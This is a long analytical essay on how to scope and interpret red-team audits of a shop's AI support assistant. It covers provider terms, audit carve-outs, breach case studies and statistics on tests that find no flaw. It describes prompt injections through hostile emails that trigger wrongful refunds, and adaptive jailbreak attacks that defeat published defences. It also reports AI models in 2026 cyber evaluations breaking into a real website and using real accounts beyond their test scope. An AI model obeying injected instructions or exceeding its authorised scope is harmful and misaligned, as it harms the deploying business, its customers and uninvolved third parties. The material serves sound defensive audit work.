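Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2020. By then the charge was trespass, according to Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020). Six years later the county agreed to pay the two men $600,000 to settle their lawsuit for wrongful arrest and defamation, according to Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*, which quotes an Ars Technica report. De Mercurio and Wynn see the settlement as confirmation that the state had authorised their work. The state did hire them, but the settlement ended the lawsuit without a judgment, so it leaves open whether the state's courts could authorise a night-time entry into a county building.

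The Iowa courts had a much better claim to that courthouse than a shop has to its provider's servers. Judges worked in the courthouse every day, whereas the shop only sends text to the servers and pays for the replies. The shop's lack of authority is therefore enough reason to exclude the infrastructure. It is also a reason to exclude the weights, since the testers would have to break into the servers to get them.

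Testing the model's behaviour is different, because the shop already has the right to send its customers' messages to the model. OpenAI's business agreement, for example, lets businesses build its models into their own applications and offer these to users. A tester who types into the shop's chat window uses access that the shop has paid for. Whether the tester may send hostile prompts depends on the provider's terms.

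### Computer-misuse law and the providers' terms

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both make it an offence to access a computer without authorisation. If a tester broke into the provider's network on the shop's instructions, the shop's signature would probably not protect him. The law is less clear about a tester who sends a hostile message through the shop's own chat window, but the shop has invited him to use it, and a dispute would more probably be about the shop's contract with its provider.

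OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict testing in their terms. OpenAI's usage policies ban "unsolicited safety testing", "circumventing our safeguards" and any breach of "another's system or property". According to a reseller's copy, OpenAI's customer agreement also forbids customers to "Reverse Engineer any aspect of the Services or the systems used to provide" them, or to let their users do so. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". They also forbid customers to "support any third party's attempt" to do this, so a customer cannot avoid the restriction by hiring someone else.

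Google, which rents out servers as well as models, runs a bug-bounty programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In the programme's rules, it says that "Google Cloud customers can authorize the penetration testing of their own applications". Some websites that carry Google's name run on other companies' systems, and for these Google tells researchers, "We can't authorize you to test these systems on behalf of their owners". A shop that rented servers from Google could therefore let testers attack its own code on those servers, but not the Google systems underneath.

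The bans on reverse engineering clearly support excluding the model's internals. A tester who collected thousands of answers to build a copy of the model would break Anthropic's ban. But the assistant's system prompt belongs to the shop, even though the provider's model processes it, so trying to extract version 14 of that prompt is an attack on the shop's property.

OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing is harder to apply, because the shop requested the audit but OpenAI did not. The ban could cover any hostile prompt sent through the assistant, or only attempts to probe OpenAI's own safeguards, which would exclude an email that tries to trigger a wrong refund. The narrower reading makes more sense for a company that wants businesses to build on its models, but the wording does not rule out the broader one. The shop should ask OpenAI before the audit and get the answer in writing.

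Even if nobody went to court, a mistake could get the shop's account suspended. Anthropic may suspend a customer that breaks its use restrictions and accepts no liability for the customer's losses, according to the clause that ConductAtlas reproduces. If the testers shared an account with the live assistant, a suspension during the audit would cut off the shop's customers waiting for refunds. Google advises people who test its products to open a separate account for testing, because it cannot guarantee that it will restore a disabled one. The shop could ask its provider for a second account with the same model and settings.

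The law and the terms therefore give the shop good reason to exclude the provider's infrastructure and attempts to copy the model. They also give it reason to seek permission before testing the model's behaviour, and perhaps to rule out certain prompts.

### Access, cost and responsibility

Without the weights, the shop's testers cannot calculate which small change to a message would most raise the chance of a harmful answer. They also cannot search the training data for planted examples. They have little choice but to exclude the inside of the model, because they cannot examine it.

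Lack of access to the provider's systems is a poor reason to leave the model's behaviour out of an audit. Someone trying to steal refunds has only a chat window and an email address, and the testers have at least as much. Lack of access does make some results harder to explain. If an injected instruction fails, testers may not be able to tell whether the model ignored it or one of the provider's hidden filters removed it.

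Cost is a more persuasive argument, especially for a small company. If each of a large model provider's many business customers hired a team to attack the same servers, they would all pay for nearly the same result. The provider would also have to distinguish a constant stream of tests from real attacks. One good test, with results that every customer could read, would be cheaper and probably more thorough.

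The same argument applies to some of the model's behaviour. If the model gives instructions for making a weapon when someone asks in a rare language, the weakness probably affects many of the provider's customers, and the provider is better placed to look for it. If the shop's testers spent half their budget on general jailbreaks, the number of attacks for each combination of attacker and unacceptable outcome would fall from about 33 to 17.

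But the provider cannot have tested how its model behaves with this system prompt, mailbox and refund tool, because no other customer has this combination. If the audit leaves the model out to avoid duplicating the provider's tests, nobody will have tested that behavior.

Deployers also argue that the provider is responsible for its own product. In April 2024 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, republished *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), an article by Schellman, a firm that sells security assessments. The article advises customers of established providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic that these providers "take on the task of securing their API endpoints" (the addresses to which the shop's software sends its requests) and their external network. It also says the providers address data privacy "at some level", so the shop has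 to find out what that level is. Schellman kept this advice when it updated its own copy in June 2026.

According to the same passage, the deployer still has several jobs. The shop has to protect its API key, the secret code that identifies its account, because anyone who steals it can run up charges in the shop's name. It also has to decide how its application handles the model's output, keep logs and watch its bill. An audit should cover all of these even if it excludes the provider.

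Responsibility also depends on what the deployer has done to the model. If a company fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on the company's own examples, Schellman wants testers to examine the training data, possible leaks of that data and the model's resistance to targeted attacks. If the shop fine-tuned its assistant on 10,000 old support conversations, the assistant might repeat a former customer's address, and the shop could not blame the provider because the shop supplied the data. A company that runs an open model on servers it manages can exclude even less, because it must also protect the model from intruders.

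The hardest case is the email theft. The provider trained a model that sometimes follows instructions in the material it reads. The shop connected that model to a mailbox open to strangers and gave it a tool that pays out money. Each company could reasonably blame the other for the danger. The provider can make the model less likely to obey the email, while the shop can require an employee to approve refunds or stop the assistant from reading unknown senders' messages. Dividing responsibility helps decide who should fix what, but the test has to cover both the model and the shop's setup, because the theft depends on both.

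### AI models that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, several AI models reached computers whose owners had not agreed to any test. The models were undergoing cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The evaluators had meant the models to attack only simulated targets.

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran exercises in which OpenAI's models had to find hidden information in a simulated environment. It told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the environment to the internet. One exercise had a fictional target whose name happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. It also found and used login details for the site. OpenAI (2026) attributes the access to the configuration error rather than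 to any sophisticated escape. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. Irregular also reported related incidents in the same environment with models from other labs, which OpenAI does not name.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the models live internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It wanted the models to work under conditions close to those of a human attacker, who can download tools. The instructions listed the simulated networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not cover what the models could do on the rest of the internet.

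The evaluation began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real accounts and services outside the simulation while trying to complete the exercise. The other 17 involved another lab's models. AISI considers the missing instructions a possible contributing cause. OpenAI mentions no broken barrier between the simulation and the internet in its account, because AISI had chosen to leave that route open. AISI relied on the models to stay within a limit that nobody had fully described.

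Earlier in July, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation had reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off to measure cyber capability. It later disclosed a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that it hosted itself, which shows that model providers also depend on suppliers.

These evaluations tested the capabilities of models and were not audits of deployed products. The evaluators told the models to attack something, often with safeguards reduced, and measured how far they got. An audit of the shop's assistant tests whether an attacker can turn a product meant to answer questions against the shop or its customers. The summer's incidents are no evidence that a support assistant would break into a stranger's website.

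A human tester who reads "the payment company is out of scope" can be expected to stop, or to phone someone if unsure. If testers use AI agents to carry out their attacks, they should also block the connection to the payment company. They cannot cut the shop's staging copy off from the internet completely, because the assistant has to call the provider's model, but they can limit the copy's outgoing traffic to the provider's address. They can also run the agent on a separate machine that can reach only the staging copy's chat window and the test mailbox.

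### The objection that attackers ignore ownership

Critics of narrow scopes point out that the contract does not limit what a criminal can attack. Someone who broke into the provider's servers might be able to read the shop's messages, including customers' addresses, without touching anything on the shop's list. In Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), Tom Gallagher, a vice-president at the company's security response centre, writes that attackers "don't care who owns the code they try to exploit" and that vulnerabilities often emerge where components meet.

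The danger raised in the objection is real, but it does not give the shop authority over anyone else's servers. It is a reason for someone with that authority to test them and for the shop to test every connection on its own side. Companies and regulators have tried several ways of getting suppliers' components tested while respecting their owners' authority.

#### Bug bounties

In December 2025 Microsoft began paying for reports of critical flaws in third-party and open-source code if the flaws directly and demonstrably affect its online services. Before that, each eligible product or service had its own scope. Now all of Microsoft's online services are in scope by default, including new ones from the day they are released. Microsoft also promises to do whatever is needed to fix a qualifying flaw, regardless of who owns the code.

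Since then, Microsoft has received more than 300 additional reports and awarded more than $800,000 for them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. That is about 4 per cent of the more than $20 million Microsoft paid in bounties over the year. The old boundaries seem to have kept out some useful reports, though the figures do not include how many of the flaws were in other companies' code.

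A bounty can pay for a finding without permitting every way of obtaining it. Researchers can download an open-source library and attack it on their own computers, and Microsoft can reward them if the flaw affects its services. Cure53's testers found the flaw in the library that ExpressAI used for Word documents in much the same way, by attacking a copy inside their client's product. The shop's provider does not distribute copies of its model, so testers cannot attack it this way. Microsoft's policy is therefore a good precedent for testing the third-party software that the shop runs itself, but not for attacking a service that runs elsewhere.

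Google's AI bounty programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. This makes it look at first like the opposite of Microsoft's programme. Google considers a bounty the wrong format for content problems and asks people to report them through its products instead. A deployer might cite this policy to justify leaving model behaviour out of an audit.

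Google's AI bounty programme does accept attacks that change a victim's account or data, or that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and it pays up to $20,000 for the most serious ones. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of attacks that qualify: an indirect prompt injection that makes Google's home assistant unlock a door, and injected text that makes an AI product summarise someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a similar distinction. They exclude jailbreaks that affect only the researcher's own session but include injections into tools whose responses lead to decisions about other users.

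Google therefore separates reports by who is harmed and how. Under the same approach, the shop could ignore a customer who coaxed the assistant into writing him a rude poem, but it would have to address a stranger's email that changed another customer's refund, even though both attacks work through the model's behaviour.

#### Pooled tests under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, uses compulsory contract terms to bring suppliers into security testing. Authorities select certain firms, which must normally undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. In these tests, testers imitate real attackers on live systems. A test may include the systems of a technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. If it does, the financial firm must take steps to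 secure the supplier's participation, and its contract must require the supplier to cooperate.

Article 26 of DORA also allows several firms to share a test. If a test for one bank might disrupt a supplier's service to customers outside DORA's scope, or expose their data, the bank and the supplier can agree in writing that the supplier will hire an external tester. One designated financial firm directs the work, and other firms that use the same supplier take part.

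Pooled testing addresses the objections about authority and duplicated cost, since the owner takes part and its customers do not each commission a separate attack. It would suit a model provider's servers well. The shop cannot use it, because DORA covers financial firms and a shop has no such power over its suppliers. Even for a bank, a pooled test of the shared infrastructure would not show how the bank's own assistant reacts to a hostile email. The bank would have to include the assistant in the test or test it separately.

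#### Negotiated permission

Providers also let selected outsiders test their models by agreement. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early model versions before release, which it describes as open-ended, with the outside teams using their own methods. AISI has red-teamed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes this as a continuing collaboration rather than a test tied to one launch.

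Such agreements can give testers much more access than a normal customer gets, including to models with the classifiers switched off. They can also bring new risks, as AISI's July evaluation showed. OpenAI said afterwards that it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions.

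A shop that spends a few thousand dollars a month on a provider's model will not get an early version of the next one. It can instead ask for written permission for named testers to send hostile prompts through a named account from 1 to 12 June, with a number to call if the provider's monitoring raises an alarm. It can also ask for the results of tests the provider has already commissioned. These might reassure the shop about the provider's servers, but those testers never saw the shop's refund tool.

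### What the shop can leave out

For the shop's assistant, the vague exclusion of "the provider" can become a list of separate decisions.

| Part of the system | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers, networks and staff | Leave out | The shop cannot authorise an attack on them |
| Weights and original training | Leave out | The shop has no access to them and did not fine-tune the model |
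| General forbidden content, such as weapons instructions | Leave out | The provider can test this for all its customers, and it is not among the shop's unacceptable outcomes |
| API key, spending limit and usage logs | Test | The shop controls them |
| Assistant's response to hostile chats and emails | Test, with the provider's written permission | It depends on the shop's own prompt, data and tools |
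| Refund tool's response to the model's output | Test | The shop wrote the tool and pays for its mistakes |

The most debatable exclusion is forbidden content. A shop that sells chemicals or serves many children would have good reason to test for it, and even an ordinary shop might want to run a few tests to check that its system prompt has not weakened the model's refusals.

If the provider refuses permission or never replies, the testers can bypass the model. They write the worst output it could produce themselves, such as forty requests for refunds of $150 each, and feed it to the refund tool in the staging copy. If the tool pays all forty, each successful hostile email could cost the shop $6,000, and the shop can add a refund limit without waiting for the provider. This test sends no hostile prompts and doesn't use the provider's service. It measures how much damage a compromised model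 could do, but not how easily a stranger could compromise it, so the shop would have to record the model's response to hostile email as untested.

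## What an excluded component does to the conclusion

When testers exclude a component, their conclusion about the rest becomes conditional. Suppose they test part A of a system but exclude part B, and they want to know whether A has some property P, such as never refunding money to a thief. Their work can support the statement "if B behaves as assumed, A has P". To conclude that A has P, a reader also needs the premise that B behaves as assumed, and the testers have no evidence for that.

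If the assumption turns out to be false, thieves may still fail to get refunds, but the audit no longer gives anyone a reason to expect that. Doubts also add up when a conclusion depends on several assumptions. If it depends on four, each 95 per cent likely to hold and independent of the others, the chance that all four hold is about 81 per cent.

### Four assumptions about the shop's provider

The shop's testers sent most of their attacks through the provider's model but examined nothing behind the provider's interface. Their conclusions depend on at least four assumptions about what happens there.

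| Assumption about the provider | What could happen if it is false | Conclusion that falls | What still stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its business customers' data apart | Another company's users receive the shop's chats and order details | Customers' addresses do not reach strangers | Limits in the shop's own refund code |
| It keeps serving the named model version | Customers use a model that nobody attacked | Hostile emails failed to trigger wrong refunds | The same limits, which do not depend on the model |
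| It protects the keys that identify its customers | A thief calls the model directly on the shop's account, bypassing the chat window's message limits | An attacker cannot run up more than $500 in charges in a day | Conclusions about refunds, because the key does not open the refund tool |
| It does not train on the shop's data | A later model repeats a customer's address to someone who has never visited the shop's website | Customers' addresses do not reach strangers | Results for the model as it was in June |

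The shop can check some of these better than others. It can log the version name that comes back with each reply, but it has to trust the provider that the name is accurate. It cannot see whether the provider mixes up customers' data on its servers. If the provider broke a promise not to train on the data, the shop would probably find out only when a later model repeated something distinctive from it.

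Some conclusions, such as the one about the $200 limit in the refund code, need no assumption about the provider. They may still need one about another excluded company, for example that the payment company does not pay the same request twice. When the shop moves a rule from the system prompt into its own code, it shortens the list of assumptions in its next audit.

### Abstraction errors

A reader who overlooks the condition may commit what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", which means judging a whole system or organisation by a part examined alone. The finding about the part can still be correct. They argue that auditors easily make this error because they are tempted to examine what is easiest to inspect instead of what carries the most risk.

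Brundage and colleagues describe the error of judging a whole system by an audit of only part of it in companies that build the most capable models, but a shop can make it too. It might audit the assistant on its website but not the internal copy its staff use, which can refund $2,000. The audit might show that the chat window withstands every attack the testers try, but miss that a developer keeps the API key in a shared folder. Or the testers might attack the assistant under different settings from those customers use.

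Safe components can also form an unsafe system. Suppose the shop issues refunds as store credit, sent to whatever email address the refund request contains. One team tests the refund tool and finds that it never pays more than $200 and never refunds an order twice. Another team tests the assistant and finds that it always asks for an order number, rejects numbers that do not exist and follows the refund policy. Both components pass, but then a stranger copies an order number from the label on a discarded parcel, complains that the kettle was broken and gives his own email address. The assistant finds the order, and the tool sends him the store credit.

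Both teams were right about what they tested. The tool and the assistant were each safe if the other checked that the person asking had placed the order, but neither did. Someone comparing the two teams' assumptions could have spotted this gap, but only if both teams had written them down. A test of the assembled system could have found it without those records.

A combination can also be safer than its parts. Brundage and colleagues note that strong controls around a model can keep the risk low even if the model has worrying capabilities. A model that obeys every hostile email would do the shop little financial harm if an employee had to approve each refund.

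Brundage and colleagues propose making the whole company the main unit of analysis. That is reasonable for a company that builds its own models, because one management controls most of what matters. But the shop's risks extend into a provider it cannot audit, and if its testers spread ten days over the entire company, they could try only a few attacks on each part. The shop can at least have them attack the assembled assistant. Brundage and colleagues also argue that abstraction errors are not rare, but they support this with reasoning and examples, not a count of audits that went wrong.

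### How accountants report what they left out

Accountants have long had to report on organisations whose suppliers they did not examine. A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's report on a service company's controls, such as limits on who can open its databases. It uses criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Business customers often ask for the report before trusting a company with their data. The service company usually has suppliers too, and its management may choose between two ways of treating them in the report, according to the AICPA (2022).

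In the carve-out method, management leaves the supplier's services out of the system description and the examination. The description must still include what the supplier does and the types of control the company expects the supplier to have, according to the accounting firm Schneider Downs. In the inclusive method, the auditor tests both companies and gives an opinion on both. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* adds that with either method the company must list the controls it expects its customers to supply. A model provider that carved out its cloud host might write that it expects the host to guard the building and customers such as the shop to cancel a developer's access when she leaves.

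An auditor can still give a clean opinion on a system after a supplier has been carved out, and a customer who reads only that opinion may not realise that the supplier is missing. The audit firm Schellman suggests that companies using the carve-out method read the supplier's own report to check whether it contains a clean opinion, whether the auditor noted exceptions that affect their service, and whether they themselves operate the controls the supplier expects of them. The AICPA is stricter about examinations of an organisation's whole programme for managing cybersecurity risk. In these, management is responsible for every control in the programme, including those that third parties perform, and must describe them all.

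Financial auditors face a different problem, called a limitation of scope, when they cannot get evidence they need. One response is a qualified opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, a US auditing standard, this means the accounts are fair "except for" the effects of a stated matter. The standard's grounds for such an opinion, quoted by the Center for Audit Quality (2020), include restrictions on the scope of the audit.

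If the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives no opinion, which is called a disclaimer. The university lecture slides *Auditors' Reports* describe such a limitation as both "material" and "pervasive". An adverse opinion, by contrast, means the auditor has the evidence and it shows that the accounts are seriously wrong.

Auditors can sometimes work around a gap. An auditor who starts in February cannot watch December's stock count, but she might count the stock in February and work backwards through the sales and delivery records. If such procedures satisfy her, the PCAOB's *AI 23* (AI here means "auditing interpretation") does not treat the scope as significantly limited, and she need not mention the problem in her report.

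### What a red-team report could borrow

The carve-out is the easiest of these methods to borrow. The shop's scope page already excludes the provider's servers. A carve-out would also state what the provider does for the assistant and which controls the testers assumed the provider has. It might read: "We did not examine the provider's servers. Our conclusions about customers' data assume that the provider keeps each client's data separate and does not train on it. We verified neither assumption."

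Testers can also adopt the list of controls expected of the customer. They might write that their conclusions about refunds hold only while the shop keeps the $200 limit in its code and the fraud team reads its alerts. The inclusive method is much harder to adopt because the provider would have to give the testers access. A company that runs an open model on its own servers could come close to using it.

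A qualified opinion fits less well, because it is an exception to an overall verdict and a red-team audit has no pass mark. But red-team reports could adopt the distinction between an exclusion both sides agreed on beforehand and evidence the testers sought but failed to get. If the provider suspended the test account on day four, the report would lack six days of planned attacks, and the scope page would not show this.

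Testers could also use a disclaimer for one unacceptable outcome at a time. If the provider refused to allow hostile prompts, the testers could write that they reached no conclusion on whether a stranger's email can trigger a refund, but still report what they found about the refund code.

Red-team audits should not copy the financial-audit rule that lets an auditor leave a missed procedure out of the report if an alternative procedure supplies the evidence. An auditor who misses a December stock count can count in February and work backwards to estimate the same quantity. Testers who bypass the model and attack the refund tool directly are answering a different question, so they should report the substitution.

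### The Drift tokens

In August 2025 attackers stole data from hundreds of companies through an AI chatbot that those companies had put on their websites. The chatbot, Drift, belonged to the sales-software company Salesloft, which had acquired it the year before, according to The Record. Many clients had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which store customer records. The connection used OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one service use an account at another without a password.

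Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired to investigate. Between March and June, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service where companies keep their code. The intruder then entered Drift's part of Amazon's cloud and took the clients' tokens.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google advisory, that the attacker used the tokens to export records from clients' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. They found that the theft did not stem from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

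One of the victims was Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it (Cloudflare, 2025). It searched the stolen text, found 104 of its API tokens and replaced them all. It found no sign that anyone had misused them. The attacker had not broken into any of Cloudflare's services or infrastructure, so the support cases would still have been stolen even if a penetration test of those services had been entirely accurate.

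In July 2025, when the intruder had been active for about four months, Salesloft's *Security & Compliance* page listed yearly SOC 2 Type 2 examinations of both the Salesloft and Drift platforms. In a Type 2 examination, an accountant tests whether controls worked over a period, not just on one date. The page also listed yearly audits against ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, and independent security assessments at least once a year.

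The public record does not show whether any of these assessments covered the GitHub account or the place where Drift kept its tokens. The assessors may have left them out, examined them and missed the weakness, or found controls that worked at the time and failed later. When CyberScoop reported on Salesloft's September update, the company had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, and its later summary of Mandiant's findings does not explain it either. The case is therefore good evidence that a supplier can pass regular audits and still have an intruder for months, but it does not prove that a carve-out was to blame.

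A client's testers could have learned something useful without touching Salesloft's systems. They could have used the client's own Drift token as if they had stolen it, and recorded which Salesforce records it opened and whether anyone noticed a bulk export. Such attacks are hard to detect because attackers with valid tokens use access that someone has already granted, so their activity looks legitimate. Krebs on Security quotes Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack, who calls the underlying problem "authorization sprawl".

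The same test could have tried the token from an unfamiliar internet address. Salesloft told clients that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a published list of addresses. The attacker connected from elsewhere, so a client that accepted the token only from those addresses would probably have stopped the theft.

The exposure could also extend beyond Drift's clients. The software company Workday disconnected Drift and began checking which of its other suppliers used Drift. A company that had never heard of Drift could have lost data it had entrusted to one of those suppliers.

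### Paradox.ai's forgotten test account

Paradox.ai makes a chatbot that screens job applicants, and many McDonald's restaurants use it through a website called McHire. In the summer of 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry described in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* how they got into the system. They found a login link for Paradox's staff and typed "123456" as both the username and the password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant whose employees all worked for Paradox. They could see how the software worked but had not yet reached any private data.

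After logging in to a test account, the researchers found a flaw in one of the system's interfaces that let them read real applicants' chats. The account alone gave access to little of value, so a tester who had found only the account might have rated it a minor problem.

The flaw exposed 64 million records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers, according to Krebs on Security (2025). According to Paradox's own statement, *Responsible Security Update* (2025), however, most of the records contained no personal information, and the researchers downloaded seven, five of which identified applicants. Paradox was confident that nobody else had used the account. The 64 million figure therefore counts accessible records rather than people whose details were taken.

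Paradox had also announced, in February 2019, that it had completed audits for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. It told Krebs on Security that at the time it did not hold its contractors to the standards it applied internally, and that this had since changed. That limited what a customer could learn from the 2019 audits, but it may have nothing to do with the test account. A technology consultant told Communications of the ACM that Paradox had created the account for its own quality checks in 2019 and never removed it.

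Paradox later tightened its password rules but did not update this account, which nobody had used since 2019. The company admitted that none of its penetration tests had found the problem, but did not say whether the account was in scope. If testers worked from a list of accounts in current use, they would have had no reason to try this one. A test of the chatbot's answers would also have missed the problem, because the researchers got in through the staff login.

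The companies in the two incidents took different views of who was responsible. McDonald's called the weakness an "unacceptable vulnerability from a third-party provider" in a statement that SC Media quoted. Cloudflare apologised to its customers and accepted responsibility for the tools it had chosen.

### Whether the provider's audits fill the gap

A deployer can argue that it doesn't need to test a supplier that has its own auditors. The auditors' reports would supply the missing premise that the excluded component behaves as assumed. The argument is strongest for controls that only an insider can inspect. After the Drift theft, Mandiant confirmed that Salesloft's and Drift's systems were technically separate, which no client could have done from outside. Relying on the supplier's auditors also saves customers from paying for duplicate tests.

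Critics reply that the provider's audits also have exclusions, and that both the provider's and the deployer's audits can exclude the same thing. Suppose the shop's developers manage their API keys on a page of the provider's website. The shop's testers leave the page out because it belongs to the provider. The provider's auditors test whether the page is secure, but they list deciding who may log in among the controls that customers must supply. A developer who has left the shop can still log in and create new keys. Neither audit would have checked her account, even if both were competent and both reports were accurate.

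The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) partly supports the critics' position. Under the guidelines, auditors should confirm that an organisation using AI services does not rely solely on its providers' audits. The word "solely" leaves room for providers' reports as part of the evidence. Auditors should also check whether independent assessments cover the customer's own configuration and the division of responsibility between customer and provider. The audit plan should include a risk assessment of upstream providers, and auditors should ask how the customer maintains assurance when a provider updates its model.

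The guidelines come from an industry association and offer no evidence that companies which follow them suffer fewer thefts, but the advice is sound. A provider's audit can support an assumption about a control only if the auditors examined that control, for the service the deployer uses and during the relevant period. A SOC 2 badge on a website does not show any of this, so the deployer has to read the report.

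The shop therefore has to check each of its four assumptions against the provider's report. A SOC 2 report could well cover the separation of customers' data and the protection of keys. The promise not to train on the data is more likely to be in the contract, and the auditors may not have tested whether the provider keeps it. They would have little reason to check how long the provider keeps a model version available, because that is a product decision, not a security control. Unless the provider supplies other evidence, the shop's own report should list the model version as an assumption that no auditor has checked.

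## What a test that finds no flaw shows

Suppose the shop's testers make about 4,000 attempts, which is all the budget allows, and finish on 12 June without obtaining a wrong refund. The shop then knows only that those attempts failed, and the next email could still work. If an email had made the assistant refund a stranger, and had done so again when the testers repeated it, that would have been enough to show that the assistant has a flaw.

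The 4,000 failures in a row are some evidence that attacks rarely work, since such a run would be practically impossible if one attempt in ten worked. The shop can calculate how often an attack could work and still produce a clean result.

### The bound for zero successes

Assume that every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances of another. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out solves the equation

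(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

These are upper limits at 95 per cent confidence, not estimates. The true rate could be anywhere below the limit, including zero.

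Harvey's *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* (2026), an announcement by a company that sells AI agents to lawyers, reports that its agents had no critical failures in more than 3,000 unique tests. The tests were part of a certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. If they had been independent and equally hard, the upper bound on the critical failure rate would be about 0.1 per cent, or up to about 1,000 critical failures in a million uses. The announcement does not define "critical" or report how many lesser failures there were, so a law firm cannot tell whether, for example, an invented court case would have counted.

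An attacker can also try more than once. If each try has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). With 3,000 tries, as many as Harvey's testers made, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. A thief can send 1,000 emails to the shop's mailbox at almost no cost, unless somebody notices them.

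### Why the bound does not strictly apply

Real tests vary in difficulty, but the formula's bound still holds for their average success rate, because for a given average, a run with no successful attacks is most likely when all the rates are equal. The average can still hide a serious weakness, since all the remaining risk could be in one category of attack. According to Harvey, the standard covers 73 categories. If the testers had divided 3,000 tests evenly, each category would have received about 41, and 41 failed attacks in a row rule out only success rates above about 7 per cent.

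Tests also overlap. The shop's budget covers about 33 attacks for each combination of attacker and unacceptable outcome, each run ten times. If all 330 runs fail, the formula gives a bound of 0.9 per cent. But ten runs of the same email reveal little about a different email. For estimating the share of possible emails that would work, the sample is only 33, and the bound rises to about 9 per cent. The same problem arises if many of Harvey's 3,000 unique tests were slight variations on a few hundred.

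The most serious difficulty is that attackers look for a weak spot and keep working on it, rather than choosing their attempts at random. Most ordinary users never try to deceive the system. If Harvey's tests were harder than a lawyer's usual requests, the bound of 1,000 failures in a million uses could be far too high for ordinary use, and it could still be far too low for someone who spends a month attacking one law firm's agent.

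### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence with a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attacker uses the result of each attempt to adjust the next one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some defences added instructions to the prompt, some retrained the model and others put a filter around it. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

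The team used automated attacks that scored each attempt and built on the best ones. It also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences for a share of $20,000. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences. For example, MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, had failed against fixed attacks in 2 per cent of cases, but it failed against adaptive attacks in 96 per cent. The most resistant of four filters failed in 71 per cent of cases.

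The human competitors beat all 40 of their challenges. On a selected subset, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the humans collectively 100 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because a group succeeds whenever any one member does.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. In one type of attack, the program had 32 sessions of five attempts at each case. Some attacks also received the filter's confidence score, which a thief emailing the shop would not see. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how long a real attacker would need, but they are good evidence that a defence's score on a fixed list of attacks predicts little about how it fares against an attacker who adapts. In the team's view, an evaluation can at most "fail to prove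 that the defense is broken".

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger competition that tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools. Over a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces for prizes worth $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which caused an agent to break its rules.

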